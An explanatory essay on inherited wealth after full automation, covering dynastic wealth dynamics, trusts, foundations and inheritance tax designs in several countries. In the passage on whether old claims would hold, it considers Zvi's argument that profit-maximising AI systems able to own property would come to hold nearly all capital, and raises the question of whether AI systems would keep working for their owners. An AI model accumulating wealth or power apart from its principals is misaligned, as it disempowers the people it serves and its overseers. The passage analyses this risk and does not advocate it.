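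These are averages, and most people receive far less. Only about 29% of Norwegians received any recorded gift or inheritance in those 19 years. For the other 71%, the share would be zero however low pay fell. Suppose two people each earn $1.8 million over the period, and one also inherits $200,000. Today the heir has 11% more than the other. If their pay fell to a tenth, the heir would have more than twice as much, $380,000 compared with $180,000.

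## Whether fortunes would keep growing from one generation to the next

Two families can inherit equal fortunes and differ widely in wealth thirty years later, because one earned a higher return, spent less or had fewer children to divide the fortune among. An heir keeps the family's place among owners of capital only if wealth per heir grows as fast as the economy.

According to Trammell, if all owners paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, nobody's relative position would change and inequality would settle at a high level, such as an income Gini of 0.95. He expects inequality to rise further, because the richest tend to save more and earn higher returns.

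### A two-point advantage over thirty years

Suppose a couple has $10 million and earns 2 percentage points a year more than other owners, whose wealth grows as fast as the economy. If the couple reinvests all of the extra return, its fortune relative to the economy will be e^(0.02 × 30), or about 1.8, times as large after 30 years. After allowing for the economy's growth, the $10 million will have become $18.2 million.

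The table shows what happens when the children divide it.

| Children | Each child inherits | Wealth of a child who marries someone without wealth | Wealth of a child who marries an equally rich heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.2 million | $18.2 million | $36.4 million |
| 2 | $9.1 million | $9.1 million | $18.2 million |
| 3 | $6.1 million | $6.1 million | $12.1 million |
| 4 | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $9.1 million |

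If heirs marry people without wealth, having two children is enough to cancel the family's advantage. To make each child as rich as the parents were, the family would need an advantage of 2.3 percentage points a year with two children and 3.7 with three. If rich heirs marry each other, even three children don't cancel the advantage.

Differences in saving matter much more when returns are high. If a family reinvests ten percentage points more of its returns than the average owner does, its wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster than the average owner's when the return is 5%. Over 30 years, this multiplies its relative wealth by 1.16. With a 30% return, its wealth grows three points a year faster and its relative wealth is multiplied by 2.5, which more than offsets splitting the fortune between two children.

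In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about inequality after AI takes over work, Scott Alexander considers how fortunes shrink when they are divided among children. If each generation splits a fortune equally among four children, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of it. He suggests that artificial wombs and robot nannies might even let rich people have thousands of children. But he doubts this would end concentrated wealth, because some rich people would have few children.

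### Why large fortunes might earn more

Some costs of investing don't depend on the amount invested. An adviser who charges $20,000 a year takes 2 percentage points off the return on $1 million and almost nothing off the return on $1 billion. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment.

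Private companies widen the gap, because ordinary investors usually can't buy their shares. According to Trammell, more companies stay private because much of their value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and publishing the details would help rivals. Large investors can pay for an investigation before they buy, so they will offer more than small investors, who can't. Extreme inequality would keep even more companies private. Companies go public partly to reach more investors, and if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would not be worth the cost of a listing.

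AI could also narrow the gap by making private companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, so that ordinary people could invest on better terms. Governments could encourage companies to go public earlier by loosening the rules for public firms or taxing private ones more heavily. Trammell doubts the gap would disappear entirely.

In the scenario Alexander describes, everyone has about equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so wealth gaps freeze. That conclusion also requires everyone to save the same fraction of their returns. Equally good advice would not make people equally patient, and at a 30% return even modest differences in saving would soon widen the gaps between families.

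Old fortunes could also miss the fastest growth. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that nobody can buy a share of every startup, and that companies in fast-growing fields often become large without much outside money. Most of the gains then go to founders, and an heir with a broad portfolio falls behind. This helps newcomers only while companies are founded by people rather than AI systems.

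### How luck concentrates wealth

Wealth can become more unequal even if no family is thriftier or better at investing than another. Economists study this with random-growth models, in which chance multiplies each family's wealth by a different factor in each period. Suppose all families start with the same wealth, and in each generation a coin toss decides whether a family's fortune rises by half or falls by half relative to the average. After ten generations, a family with five wins and five losses has 24% of the average, and the luckiest 5.5% of families own 53% of all wealth. Inequality keeps growing with each further generation of coin tosses.

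Most of these models therefore include something that stops the spread, such as deaths, bankruptcies or savings from wages. The result is usually a stable distribution with a long upper tail. Its shape depends on how fast surviving fortunes grow and how often families lose them.

Families can change places even when the overall distribution of wealth is stable. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on a 2023 model by Bouchaud and Farmer, simulates a million dynasties and finds a wealth Gini of 0.883 on a single date. Bouchaud and Farmer had reported 0.7 because they averaged each dynasty's wealth over 250 dates before comparing dynasties. Averaging would have made no difference if every dynasty had kept its place, so the lower figure shows that dynasties rise and fall. But 0.7 is still high for an average over so many dates, so the effects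 of good luck fade slowly.

### Automation in a random-growth model

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) uses a random-growth model to study automation. In the basic version, all households earn the same return, and each faces a constant risk of losing all its assets and being left with only its wages. Inequality at the top then equals the capital share of income after depreciation, so it rises as machines take over work.

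Surviving fortunes have to grow fast enough to replace what unlucky households lose. Suppose 2% of households lose their capital each year. The model counts future wages as part of wealth, and households can't lose those. If capital provides 20% of income, households lose 2% × 20%, or 0.4%, of total wealth each year, so surviving fortunes grow 0.4% a year relative to the economy. If capital provides 95% of income, they grow 1.9% a year. The model's measure of top inequality is this growth rate divided by the 2% risk of loss, which is 0.2 in the first example and 0.95 in the second.

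When the measure is 0.2, the richest 0.1% own 16% of the wealth of the richest 1%. They own half at 0.7 and 89% at 0.95.

The jump to 0.95 takes the formula far beyond the economies Moll and colleagues studied, and the basic version fits even today's economy poorly, giving a value of about 0.2 when the measured value for wealth is about 0.7. Moll and colleagues can match the measured value by letting some investors have runs of high returns and others runs of low ones. But families then move in and out of the top more often, so in the version that fits better, any particular fortune is less likely to last.

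They then estimate what the automation of routine jobs has done since 1980. In their model, this automation raises the same measure for incomes from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase in the data. The share of the top 1%'s income that goes to the top 0.1% rises from 35% to 45%. This estimate is probably too high, because they set the amount of automation to match the whole fall in labor's share. If housing costs or higher markups caused part of that fall, as Rognlie's work suggests, automation explains less of the inequality. The model also simplifies bequests, so it can't show how a fortune changes as parents die and children divide it.

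### A simulation in which nobody inherits a fortune

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by the computer scientist Leonard Wossnig, follows 2,000 simulated people for 600 periods. Wealth becomes concentrated because some people earn higher returns than others for years at a time. Wossnig measures how much returns differ by their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average.

| Typical difference in returns | Wealth Gini | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
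|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

In all three runs, wealth concentration settles at a steady level instead of rising without limit. The middle row uses published estimates of how much returns differ between households, and its figures roughly match wealth concentration in rich countries.

Wealth concentration levels off partly because high returns don't last. In the simulation, an investor's advantage shrinks by 8% a year, so a lead of 5 percentage points falls to about 0.4 points after 30 years. Over that time, the investor's wealth relative to the average grows about 1.8-fold, compared with 4.5-fold if the lead had stayed at 5 points.

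The other reasons concern the third premise. In the simulation, about 2% of people die each period and newcomers with little wealth replace them, so no one inherits a fortune. Workers also keep buying shares out of their pay, which stops the rich from ending up with everything. Neither effect would limit the concentration of wealth in an economy where heirs replaced their parents and wages were negligible. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that fortunes would stop growing after full automation, though it is good evidence that small differences in returns can produce very unequal wealth.

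The owners who gain the most may also live in another country. In the version of Wossnig's model where a foreign company owns the AI, the company reinvests its license fees in local shares and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. That result is extreme because this version leaves out trade in goods, so the company can spend its fees only on local assets.

### Who would end up with the wealth

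Trammell and Patel predict that most wealth will eventually belong to people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk so that wealth grows as fast as possible over a long series of investments. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year. If you invest all of your $100, one good year and one bad year will leave you with $100. If you invest half of your money each year and keep the rest in cash, you will have $150 after the good year and $112.50 after the bad one. When everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

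Fortunes could take a long time to diverge. A family whose wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else's takes about 140 years to double its wealth relative to theirs, and would have to keep up the same habits for more than four generations.

Heirs may not save enough to keep a fortune growing. The average Swedish heir, for example, used up an inheritance within a decade, although wealthy heirs kept almost all of theirs. A trust can limit what heirs spend, and Trammell expects rich families to use such arrangements more as the consequences of losing a fortune get worse. He also thinks AI agents may be easier than people to bind to a fixed policy. An AI trustee might never grant an heir an exception.

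A trust can stop heirs from spending a fortune, but each generation may still divide it among more people. If each heir has two children and nobody marries into money, eight great-grandchildren share what one founder had. To make each of them as rich as the founder relative to the economy, the trust would have to grow 2.3 percentage points a year faster than the economy. In the automated case with ordinary returns, that is impossible even if the trust pays out nothing, because returns are only 2 points above growth. In the case with high returns, the trust could pay out 7.7% of its wealth a year and still meet the target.

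Giving a fortune to a charitable foundation ends the family's claim to it, but the fortune can keep growing. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. The table shows what happens to a foundation that spends exactly 5%.

| Case | Return | Growth of the economy | Foundation's size after 30 years, relative to the economy | Spending rate that would keep it level |
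|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 5% | 2% | 0.55 times its starting size | 3% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 5% | 3% | 0.41 times | 2% |
| Automated case with high returns | 30% | 20% | 4.5 times | 10% |

The 5% minimum payout makes foundations shrink relative to the economy when returns are ordinary, but it barely restrains them when returns are high. Trammell therefore calls it close to meaningless in a fully automated world. He expects foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of all income. If he is right, much of the capital could end up with institutions that have no heirs, and the public would benefit only as far as their missions and spending allowed.

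### Whether old claims would hold

Fortunes can last for generations only if governments and courts keep honoring them, and in the past they have sometimes stopped. English-speaking countries once let landowners use a fee tail, which kept an estate in the family by preventing heirs from selling it. According to Trammell, most of the Western world abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. The United States also stopped recognizing a form of property when it abolished slavery.

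The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but finds some of the unstated ones implausible. The most important of these is that people, not AI systems, would go on owning the capital. He argues that AI systems built to earn the highest return would outperform human investors, so if they could own property, they would eventually own nearly all of it without anyone having to take it by force.

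The speed of such a change depends on how much faster AI systems' wealth grows than people's. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all capital. If their wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster, they will own half of all capital after about 46 years. If it grows 2 points faster, they will need about 230 years. If AI systems instead invest for human owners and hand over the returns, their own share won't grow, however well they invest. The disagreement is therefore partly about law and partly about whether AI systems would keep working for their owners.

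Owners might also lose control without losing their legal title. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical kingdom where some nobles make the laws and finances so complicated that others lose their property through proper legal procedure. An heir who owns shares through a pension fund, several intermediaries and a company run by AI might be in a similar position. Beren writes that in today's funds, each intermediary takes a cut and the saver has no say in the companies at the end of the chain.

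The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money and prices would survive human-level AI, because even an extremely rich economy has limits and needs a way to allocate what it produces. This is a good reason to expect markets to last. It doesn't show that a particular family would keep its fortune, since a market works just as well after a government has taxed that fortune or transferred it to someone else.

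Alexander thinks high taxes on wealth are fairly likely if governments remain democratic, because voters would have less patience with rich people whose capital no longer depended on anyone's work or enterprise. Zvi also expects massive redistribution if people keep meaningful democratic control.

It is uncertain whether workers would keep their political power. One theory of democracy holds that they won it because industry needed them, and would lose it once machines could replace them. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to cause great damage can also give people power, and that AI may give more people this ability. A commenter on their essay objects that a government run largely by machines would have little to fear from a biological weapon, and that if such threats did work, the government would have a reason to want fewer people. This objection seriously weakens their reply. Elections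 and courts might still outlast the need for workers, because officials and voters are used to them, but nobody knows for how long.

Zvi also doubts that the richest people would die at all in a world with such advanced technology. If people stopped dying, fortunes would persist without inheritance, and the main divide might be between older and younger people. Alexander imagines people alive today earning a thousand years of compound returns on even modest savings, while those born later start with only a basic income from the state.

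## What a tax on inherited wealth can be charged on

If voters wanted to limit inherited fortunes, lawmakers would first have to decide what to tax. There are four main designs:

- An estate tax takes a share of everything a dead person leaves. The executor pays it before the heirs divide the rest.
- An inheritance tax takes a share of what each heir receives from that person, and each heir pays it.
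- A lifetime receipts tax takes a share of all the gifts and inheritances a person has received over life, whoever they came from. Each new gift or bequest adds to the recipient's total.
- A tax on unrealized gains at death treats a person's assets as if they had sold them on the day they died. The estate pays tax on the difference between that day's value and the price the person paid.

### One family under four taxes

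Fay is a widow with $20 million in shares that she bought for $1 million. To make the designs comparable, suppose that the estate, inheritance and lifetime receipts taxes each exempt $2 million and take 40% of the rest. The estate tax applies the exemption once per estate, the inheritance tax once per heir, and the lifetime receipts tax once per recipient's lifetime. The tax on gains has no exemption and takes 20%.

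Fay might also give away 40% of her shares ten years before she dies, when that 40% is worth $4 million. By her death those shares have doubled in value to $8 million, and the shares she kept are worth $12 million. Suppose the estate and inheritance taxes ignore gifts made more than seven years before death. The table shows the total tax in millions of dollars.

| Tax | One heir, no gift | Four heirs, no gift | One heir, early gift | Four heirs, early gift |
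|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Inheritance tax | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Lifetime receipts tax | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Tax on gains at death | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.3, and 1.5 when the heir sells | 2.3, and 1.5 when the heirs sell |

The number of heirs Fay has does not affect the estate tax. She can lower the tax only by giving shares away early enough or by leaving them to a recipient the tax exempts, such as a charity.

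Splitting her estate among several heirs lowers the inheritance tax, because every heir has an exemption. Passing on wealth in several steps also lowers it. If her late husband had owned half of the shares and left them directly to the four children, each child would have used two exemptions, and the family would have paid $1.6 million instead of $4.8 million.

Under the lifetime receipts tax, the children would pay $4.8 million whether the shares came from one parent or two. Each child's tax would depend on how much they had already received from other people. A child who once inherited $2 million from an aunt would owe $2 million on a quarter of Fay's estate, while the others would owe $1.2 million each. Fay could therefore cut the tax by leaving more to people who have received little. An early gift would still help, because the tax counts its value on the day she makes it and ignores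 later growth.

The tax on gains does not depend on who inherits or how much they receive. A neighbor who left $20 million in cash would owe none of it. Fay's gift only postpones part of the tax, because the recipients take over her purchase price and owe tax on the whole rise in value when they sell.

The designs also differ in the next generation. Once the estate has paid tax on the gain, the heir is treated as having bought the shares for $20 million. If they are still worth $20 million when the heir dies, a tax on gains brings in nothing, while the other three taxes apply again in full. The faster share prices rise, the smaller this difference is. Suppose an heir's fortune keeps pace with the economy for 30 years and grows only through rising share prices. Leaving inflation aside, gains would make up 45% of the fortune in the present-day case, 59% in the automated case with ordinary returns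 and over 99% in the automated case with high returns. With growth of 20% a year, a tax on gains and a tax on the whole estate have almost the same base.

### Exemptions, gifts, spouses and charities

A large exemption can matter more than the rate. A 40% estate tax takes 36% of Fay's fortune if $2 million is exempt, but only 10% if $15 million is exempt.

Without a rule about gifts, anyone could avoid a tax at death by giving everything away the week before. Some countries count only gifts made in the last several years before death, called a recall period. Others keep a lifetime total. A recall period favors people rich enough to give early. Fay can give away $8 million and live comfortably on the rest, but a retired couple whose only asset is their house can't give it away and still have it to live on.

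Most countries exempt what spouses leave each other, so the tax applies about once per generation. Many also exempt gifts to charity. If Fay leaves $5 million to a charity and the estate tax rate is 40%, the tax falls by $2 million, so her heirs receive only $3 million less. Heirs of family homes and firms often get a discount too. *Inheritance tax regimes*, a comparison of selected European countries and the United States, finds that most of them favor transfers within families, especially of business assets and homes.

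The usual argument for a discount on firms is that the heirs may have no cash to pay the tax. At a 5% return, $7.2 million in tax equals more than seven years of income from Fay's shares. At a 30% return it equals about 14 months, so the argument would be much weaker in the automated case with high returns. Even then, a company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, so its owners would need time to pay.

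### The law in four countries

The table applies each country's rules to a parent who leaves 20 million in local currency and has made no earlier gifts. The last column assumes that the shares are a controlling stake in a private trading company that qualifies for relief. The American figures are for deaths in 2026, the British ones follow the rules that took effect in April 2026, and the Irish ones use the threshold set in October 2024.

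| Country and tax | Tax-free amount | Earlier gifts that count | Listed shares, one child | Listed shares, four children | Family company, one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, estate tax, 40% | $15 million per giver | All, above a yearly allowance | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Britain, estate tax, 40% | £325,000 per giver | Last seven years | £7.9 million | £7.9 million | £3.4 million |
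| Germany, inheritance tax, 7–30% for children | €400,000 from each parent | Last ten years | €5.3 million | €3.5 million | €0.5 million |
| Ireland, lifetime receipts tax, 33% | €400,000 from both parents together | All since December 1991 | €6.5 million | €6.1 million | €0.5 million |

Britain's inheritance tax applies to the whole estate, despite its name. A parent who leaves a home to their children can pass on up to £175,000 more free of tax, though large estates lose this extra allowance.

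### The United States and the purchase-price reset

The IRS web page *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* gives the US exclusion, or tax-free amount, as $15 million for 2026. Congress set that amount in a July 2025 law. It rises to $15.48 million for deaths in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026). The top rate has been 40% since 2013.

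The exclusion has risen so much since 2017 that Fay's estate would now owe about two-thirds less tax, even though the rate hasn't changed. Her estate would have owed $5.8 million in 2017, when the exclusion was $5.49 million, and $3.5 million in 2018, when it was $11.18 million. It would owe $2 million now. If her husband's executor had filed the right form, her estate could also use any of his exclusion that his estate hadn't used, and it might owe nothing.

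Gifts and bequests share one exclusion, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025). Any amount above the yearly allowance of $19,000 per recipient reduces what the giver can leave tax-free. Fay can give four children $760,000 over ten years within the yearly allowances, without using any of the exclusion. Above the exclusion, giving costs less than bequeathing, because the estate tax also applies to the money used to pay it. For a child to receive $1 million, a parent has to spend $1.4 million on a gift and its tax, or leave about $1.67 million.

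The United States does not tax unrealized gains at death. It resets an asset's purchase price, which tax lawyers call the basis, to its value on the day of death. Fay's heirs can sell her shares the next day for $20 million and owe no tax on the $19 million the shares gained while she owned them.

The reset rewards people for holding assets until they die. If Fay sold everything just before her death, she would owe 23.8% of the gain, or $4.5 million, and her estate would owe another $0.2 million. If she kept the assets until she died, the total would be $2 million. A tax on gains at death would remove the difference, because the family would pay $4.7 million either way. Canada does roughly this. It has no estate tax, but it treats most assets as sold at death, unless they go to a spouse, and taxes half of the gain as income.

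The reset also makes early gifts less attractive. Under current law, Fay's early gift would cut her estate tax from $2 million to $0.4 million. But the recipients would keep her old purchase price and would owe about $1.8 million if they sold the shares when she died. The family would then pay about $0.2 million more than if she had given nothing away, so the gift saves tax only if the recipients don't sell.

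In the United States, heirs who sell inherited property must use its estate tax value as their purchase price, so they can't report a low value for estate tax and a high one for capital gains tax. The rule does little when the estate owes no tax, because heirs then have reason to want a high valuation, which reduces their tax when they sell. Britain and Ireland also reset the purchase price at death. In Germany, an heir who sells inherited shares pays income tax on the whole gain since the original purchase.

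American tax relief for family firms mostly gives them more time to pay. If a closely held business makes up more than 35% of an estate, the executor can spread the tax on it over about 14 years. The IRS charges 2% interest on the tax on part of the business's value. That part is capped at $1.94 million for deaths in 2026, according to Evans Legal's *Official Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Family farms can be valued on their farming income instead of what a developer would pay, which can lower the taxable value by at most $1.46 million.

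### Britain and Ireland

Until April 2026, British business owners could leave an unlisted trading company or a farm of any size free of inheritance tax. Now only the first £2.5 million per person is fully exempt. Half of the value above that is taxable, which makes the effective rate 20%, and heirs can pay over ten years without interest.

Britain is also due to count unused pension savings as part of the estate from April 2027. Until then, people with other money to live on have a reason to leave their pension untouched and pass it on.

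Early gifts save far more tax under Britain's seven-year rule than under the American system. A parent who gives away £20 million in shares and lives another seven years pays no inheritance tax on them. The gift can trigger capital gains tax, but owners of family firms can usually pass that liability to the recipient, who pays only when selling the shares.

Ireland's Capital Acquisitions Tax comes close to a pure lifetime receipts tax. It adds up what a person has received since December 5, 1991, and takes 33% of everything above a threshold. But it keeps separate totals for different relationships. An inheritance from an aunt has its own €40,000 threshold and doesn't reduce the €400,000 a child can receive tax-free from parents, so a person with several rich relatives can pay less tax than one who inherits the same amount from a parent alone.

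Ireland also reduces the taxable value of a qualifying family business by 90%. This discount matters far more to a business family than the choice of design. It cuts the tax on a €20 million company from €6.5 million to about €0.5 million, while leaving listed shares of the same value to four children instead of one saves €0.4 million.

### Germany's discount for business assets

German heirs who keep a business for at least five years and hold its payroll stable pay no tax on 85% of its value. This relief dates from 2009 (Rath 2026, *Erbschaftsteuer vor Gericht*). For a company with limited liability, it generally applies only if the deceased owner held more than 25% of the shares. The heir to €20 million in listed shares therefore pays more than ten times as much tax as the heir to a qualifying company of the same value.

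For business assets worth more than €26 million per heir, the discount is no longer automatic. Heirs can instead apply for a waiver by showing that they can't pay the tax from their other wealth. They have to use half of what they own outside the business to pay the tax, and the tax office cancels the rest of the bill. Someone who inherits a €100 million company and owns nothing else can pay nothing, while an heir to the same company with €10 million in savings might have to pay up to €5 million. Rich parents therefore have a reason to pass a company to a child before the child owns anything. A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, puts the cost of the reliefs for business assets at €8.8 billion a year, making them the largest tax break in the government's subsidy report.

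Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard two challenges to the inheritance tax on October 12 and 13, 2026. PwC Deutschland's *BVerfG* (2026) summarizes both. Bavaria's government argues that the federal parliament had no power to pass the law, and that parliament should have raised the allowances as prices rose and taken account of regional differences in house prices. In the second case, a man who inherited securities and real estate from his aunt objects that heirs to businesses get relief and he doesn't.

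Rath's report from the hearing suggests that the reliefs will change less than many people expect. The court approved the 85% discount in principle in 2014 and objected only to applying it automatically to very large businesses, so parliament added the test of need in 2016. The court had not ruled by early December.

The German government's panel of economic advisers wants parliament to go further. The German Council of Economic Experts' *Strengthening wealth accumulation, taxing inheritances and gifts more evenly* (2025) makes three main proposals:

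- One lifetime allowance would cover everything a person receives, replacing allowances that people can use several times. This would move Germany toward a lifetime receipts tax.
- The discount for businesses worth less than €26 million would shrink considerably, and heirs could postpone payment instead.
- Parliament would abolish or sharply restrict the waiver above €26 million, which the Council considers open to tax planning. Generous deferral, and perhaps lower rates, would keep the tax from overburdening firms.

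Deferral directly addresses the worry that heirs lack the cash to pay the tax, while a discount also benefits heirs who could easily pay. The German discount has another drawback, because heirs keep the discount only if they hold on to the firm, even if someone else would run it better. In *Erbschaftsteuer*, Poelchau (2026) reports on a new study finding that heirs of large firms mostly pay hardly any tax and that this can also be bad for the firm.

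### Falling average rates

The average tax rate on inheritances is inheritance tax revenue divided by everything people pass on, including what is exempt. Guzzardi and Morelli estimate that between 1995 and 2020 this rate fell in the world as a whole, the European Union and the United States, while inheritances grew relative to national income. In their charts, the world average stays between about 1.5% and 4%. A 3% rate would raise about 0.3% of national income in the present-day case, 1% in the automated case with ordinary returns and 0.2% in the automated case with high returns.

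South Korea is one of the exceptions, as its rate rose along with its inheritances, staying between about 4% and 10%. This is probably because the country has a top rate of 50% and had not changed its tax brackets since 2000, so rising asset prices pushed more estates into higher brackets.

The size of the fall elsewhere is uncertain because the flow of inheritances is an estimate. If gifts are assumed to grow from 20% to 40% of bequests, the estimated flow rises by a sixth and the average tax rate falls by a seventh, even if no family pays less tax. But changes in the law also suggest a fall. Asher, Giangregorio and colleagues (2026) assembled a database of these taxes in more than 170 countries and find that since the 1980s fewer countries have used them and the taxes have become less progressive.

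Italy and France show how much inheritance tax revenue depends on the law. Morelli says in the CUNY Graduate Center interview that the two countries have similar amounts of wealth and pass on similar amounts each year, but Italy collects less than €1 billion and France more than €15 billion. If each passes on about €250 billion a year, the average tax rate is below 0.4% in Italy and about 6% in France. Italy had no inheritance tax between 2001 and 2006, and it now taxes bequests of more than €10 million at about 1% of their value, a sixth of the rate in the 1990s.

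### Taxing shares in a few private companies

In an automated economy, the largest fortunes might consist mostly of shares in a few private companies. If a founder left $20 billion of such shares, the estate, inheritance and lifetime receipts taxes in Fay's example would each take about $8 billion. Splitting the fortune among four heirs would save only $2.4 million, because the exemptions are so small relative to the fortune.

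The designs differ more if the founder wants to spread the fortune widely. Leaving $2 million each to 10,000 people would incur no inheritance tax or lifetime receipts tax, while the estate tax would still take $8 billion. A government worried that most people will own no capital has good reason to encourage such bequests. A lifetime receipts tax does so more reliably than an inheritance tax, because a family can't use a new exemption for every giver.

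An exemption for gifts can shelter far more wealth when companies grow quickly. Suppose someone uses the American exclusion to give away $15 million of shares ten years before death. In the present-day case, those shares will be worth about $18 million at death. In the automated case with high returns, they will be worth $93 million. The exclusion rises only with inflation, so it would not keep up with the shares. Lawmakers could count old gifts at their value on the day of death, or raise their recorded value each year by the growth of the economy. A seven-year recall period would be much worse, since the whole $20 billion could pass untaxed.

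For a founder, whose shares usually cost almost nothing, a tax on gains at death would raise nearly as much as an estate tax at the same rate. But capital gains rates are usually lower, and the taxable amount shrinks after the first death unless the company keeps growing. Taxing the gains only when the heirs sell is simpler, but a family that never sells would never pay.

A tax paid in cash depends on what a private company is worth, which nobody knows exactly. The government could avoid most of this problem by taking shares as payment, because 40% of the shares is 40% of the company whatever it is worth. The company would need to be valued only to apply the exemption. In South Korea, the family of Kim Jung-ju, who founded the video game company Nexon, paid part of its tax this way in 2023, with about 29% of the family's holding company, NXC. The government tried to sell the stake that December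 but found no bidders, because a buyer would have had no control over the company.

A lifetime receipts tax without a discount for business assets, payable in shares, therefore seems to fit this kind of wealth best. The government would need protection as a minority owner, because a family that controls a company can pay itself large salaries or issue new shares to itself. An estate tax that counts all lifetime gifts would raise nearly as much from the largest fortunes and be easier to run, since the tax office would track one giver instead of every recipient over several decades.

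## How high the tax rate should be

Raising the tax on inheritances brings in more money for people who inherit nothing, until parents respond by leaving so much less that revenue falls. The tax rate at which that happens depends largely on why parents leave money.

### Why people leave bequests

Take a widower with $1 million who learns that his children will pay 40% tax on whatever he leaves. His response depends on his motive:

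- If the bequest is an accident, because he is keeping the money for a long old age and happens to die early, the tax doesn't change how much he saves. The children receive $600,000, and only they lose. The same goes for someone who holds on to wealth for the standing or power it brings.
- If he enjoys giving, his response could go either way. Each dollar he leaves now does less for the children, so he might spend more on himself. But if he is determined that they receive the full $1 million, he will have to save more.
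- If he cares how well his children live, and they care in the same way about theirs, the tax hurts the giver as well as the heirs. Such a family plans generations ahead, so it may change its saving long before anyone pays the tax.
- If the bequest is a reward for care, the tax takes 40% of what his daughter gets for looking after him. She might visit less, or he might pay her during his lifetime instead.

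The case against a tax is strongest when people leave bequests out of altruism. In the 1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed that the best long-run tax on capital is zero in models where families behave like a single person who never dies. In those models even a small permanent tax eventually causes an enormous fall in saving.

Measured responses are far smaller. *Inheritance and Labor Supply* (Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that puts the elasticity of reported estates at 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that they shrink by 1% to 2% when the share heirs keep falls by 10%. At that elasticity, a 40% tax would make reported estates 5% to 10% smaller than they would be with no tax. Later work it cites found very small changes in real behavior, so much of the response may be in what families report. These estimates could still miss a slow effect, since people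 build fortunes over decades and few researchers can follow a tax change for that long.

### Piketty and Saez's formula

Piketty and Saez (2012), in *A Theory of Optimal Inheritance Taxation*, which the journal *Econometrica* published the following year, calculate the tax rate that would be best for people who inherit nothing, roughly half the population. These people gain from the tax because the revenue lowers the tax on their pay. They lose because their own children will owe tax on whatever they manage to leave. The best rate balances the two:

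best rate = (1 − c × left / (pay × R/G)) / (1 + e)

- e is the elasticity of bequests, the measure of how much less people leave when heirs keep less.
- "left" is the average bequest that people without an inheritance leave to their own children, as a fraction of the average for everyone. The more they leave, the more the tax costs them.
- "pay" is their average pay as a fraction of everyone's. The more they earn, the more they gain from a lower tax on work.
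- R/G is the factor by which untouched wealth outgrows the economy over a generation. When it is large, $1 of tax on what a bequest has grown into costs the parent much less than $1 today.
- c is the net cost to the government of cutting the tax on work by $1. It is below 1, because people work a little more when they keep more of their pay. It equals 1 − e_L × t / (1 − t), where t is the tax rate on pay and e_L is the elasticity of earnings.

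For example, suppose people without an inheritance earn 90% of average pay and leave half the average bequest. If both elasticities are 0.2 and the tax on pay is 30%, c is 0.91. In the present-day case, returns exceed growth by 3 percentage points a year, so R/G is about 2.46 over 30 years. The second term in the bracket is then 0.91 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 2.46), or 0.21, and the best rate is 0.79 / 1.2, or 66%.

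The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best rate |
|---|---|
| As above | 66% |
| People without an inheritance leave as much as everyone else | 49% |
| Only half of the motive for leaving money is concern for what heirs receive | 75% |
| The elasticity of bequests is 1 instead of 0.2 | 40% |
| Wealth grows no faster than the economy | 41% |

Piketty and Saez use French and American data to estimate that the best inheritance tax rate is 50% to 60%, and possibly more for the largest bequests. In an extreme example, they find that a 90% tax is best for people without an inheritance if those people earn average pay but expect to leave only a tenth of the average bequest, and nobody changes their behavior because of the tax. People's expectations matter as much as the facts, since everybody will want a low rate if everybody expects to leave a fortune.

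The formula also depends on a moral choice. Piketty and Saez count only the welfare of people who inherit nothing, on the grounds that nobody earns an inheritance. Under the same formula, a government that cared mostly about heirs would subsidize bequests.

### The case for a subsidy

In *Progressive Estate Taxation*, Farhi and Werning (2010) argue for subsidizing bequests on grounds that do not favor heirs over anyone else. In their model, parents differ in earning ability, and each leaves a bequest to one child. Parents care about their children, but less than about themselves. A government that also counts the children's welfare directly will therefore want larger bequests than parents choose to leave, and a subsidy encourages them.

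The subsidy rate should fall as bequests grow, because an extra dollar does more for a poor child than for a rich one. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, the rate should be inversely proportional to what the child spends. For example, if the rate is 40% for a child who spends $25,000 a year, it should be 10% for one who spends $100,000 and 1% for one who spends $1 million. Farhi and Werning note that most countries already have something like this, since they subsidize education and don't let children inherit debts.

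When Farhi and Werning rule out subsidies, the best policy is no tax up to an exemption and a rising rate above it, which is closer to existing law. But the exemption depends on how far the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. If the return doesn't fall, the exemption becomes infinite and the tax disappears. Trammell and Patel expect something close to this under full automation, when inheritance would matter most, so this argument for taxing large estates would be weakest then.

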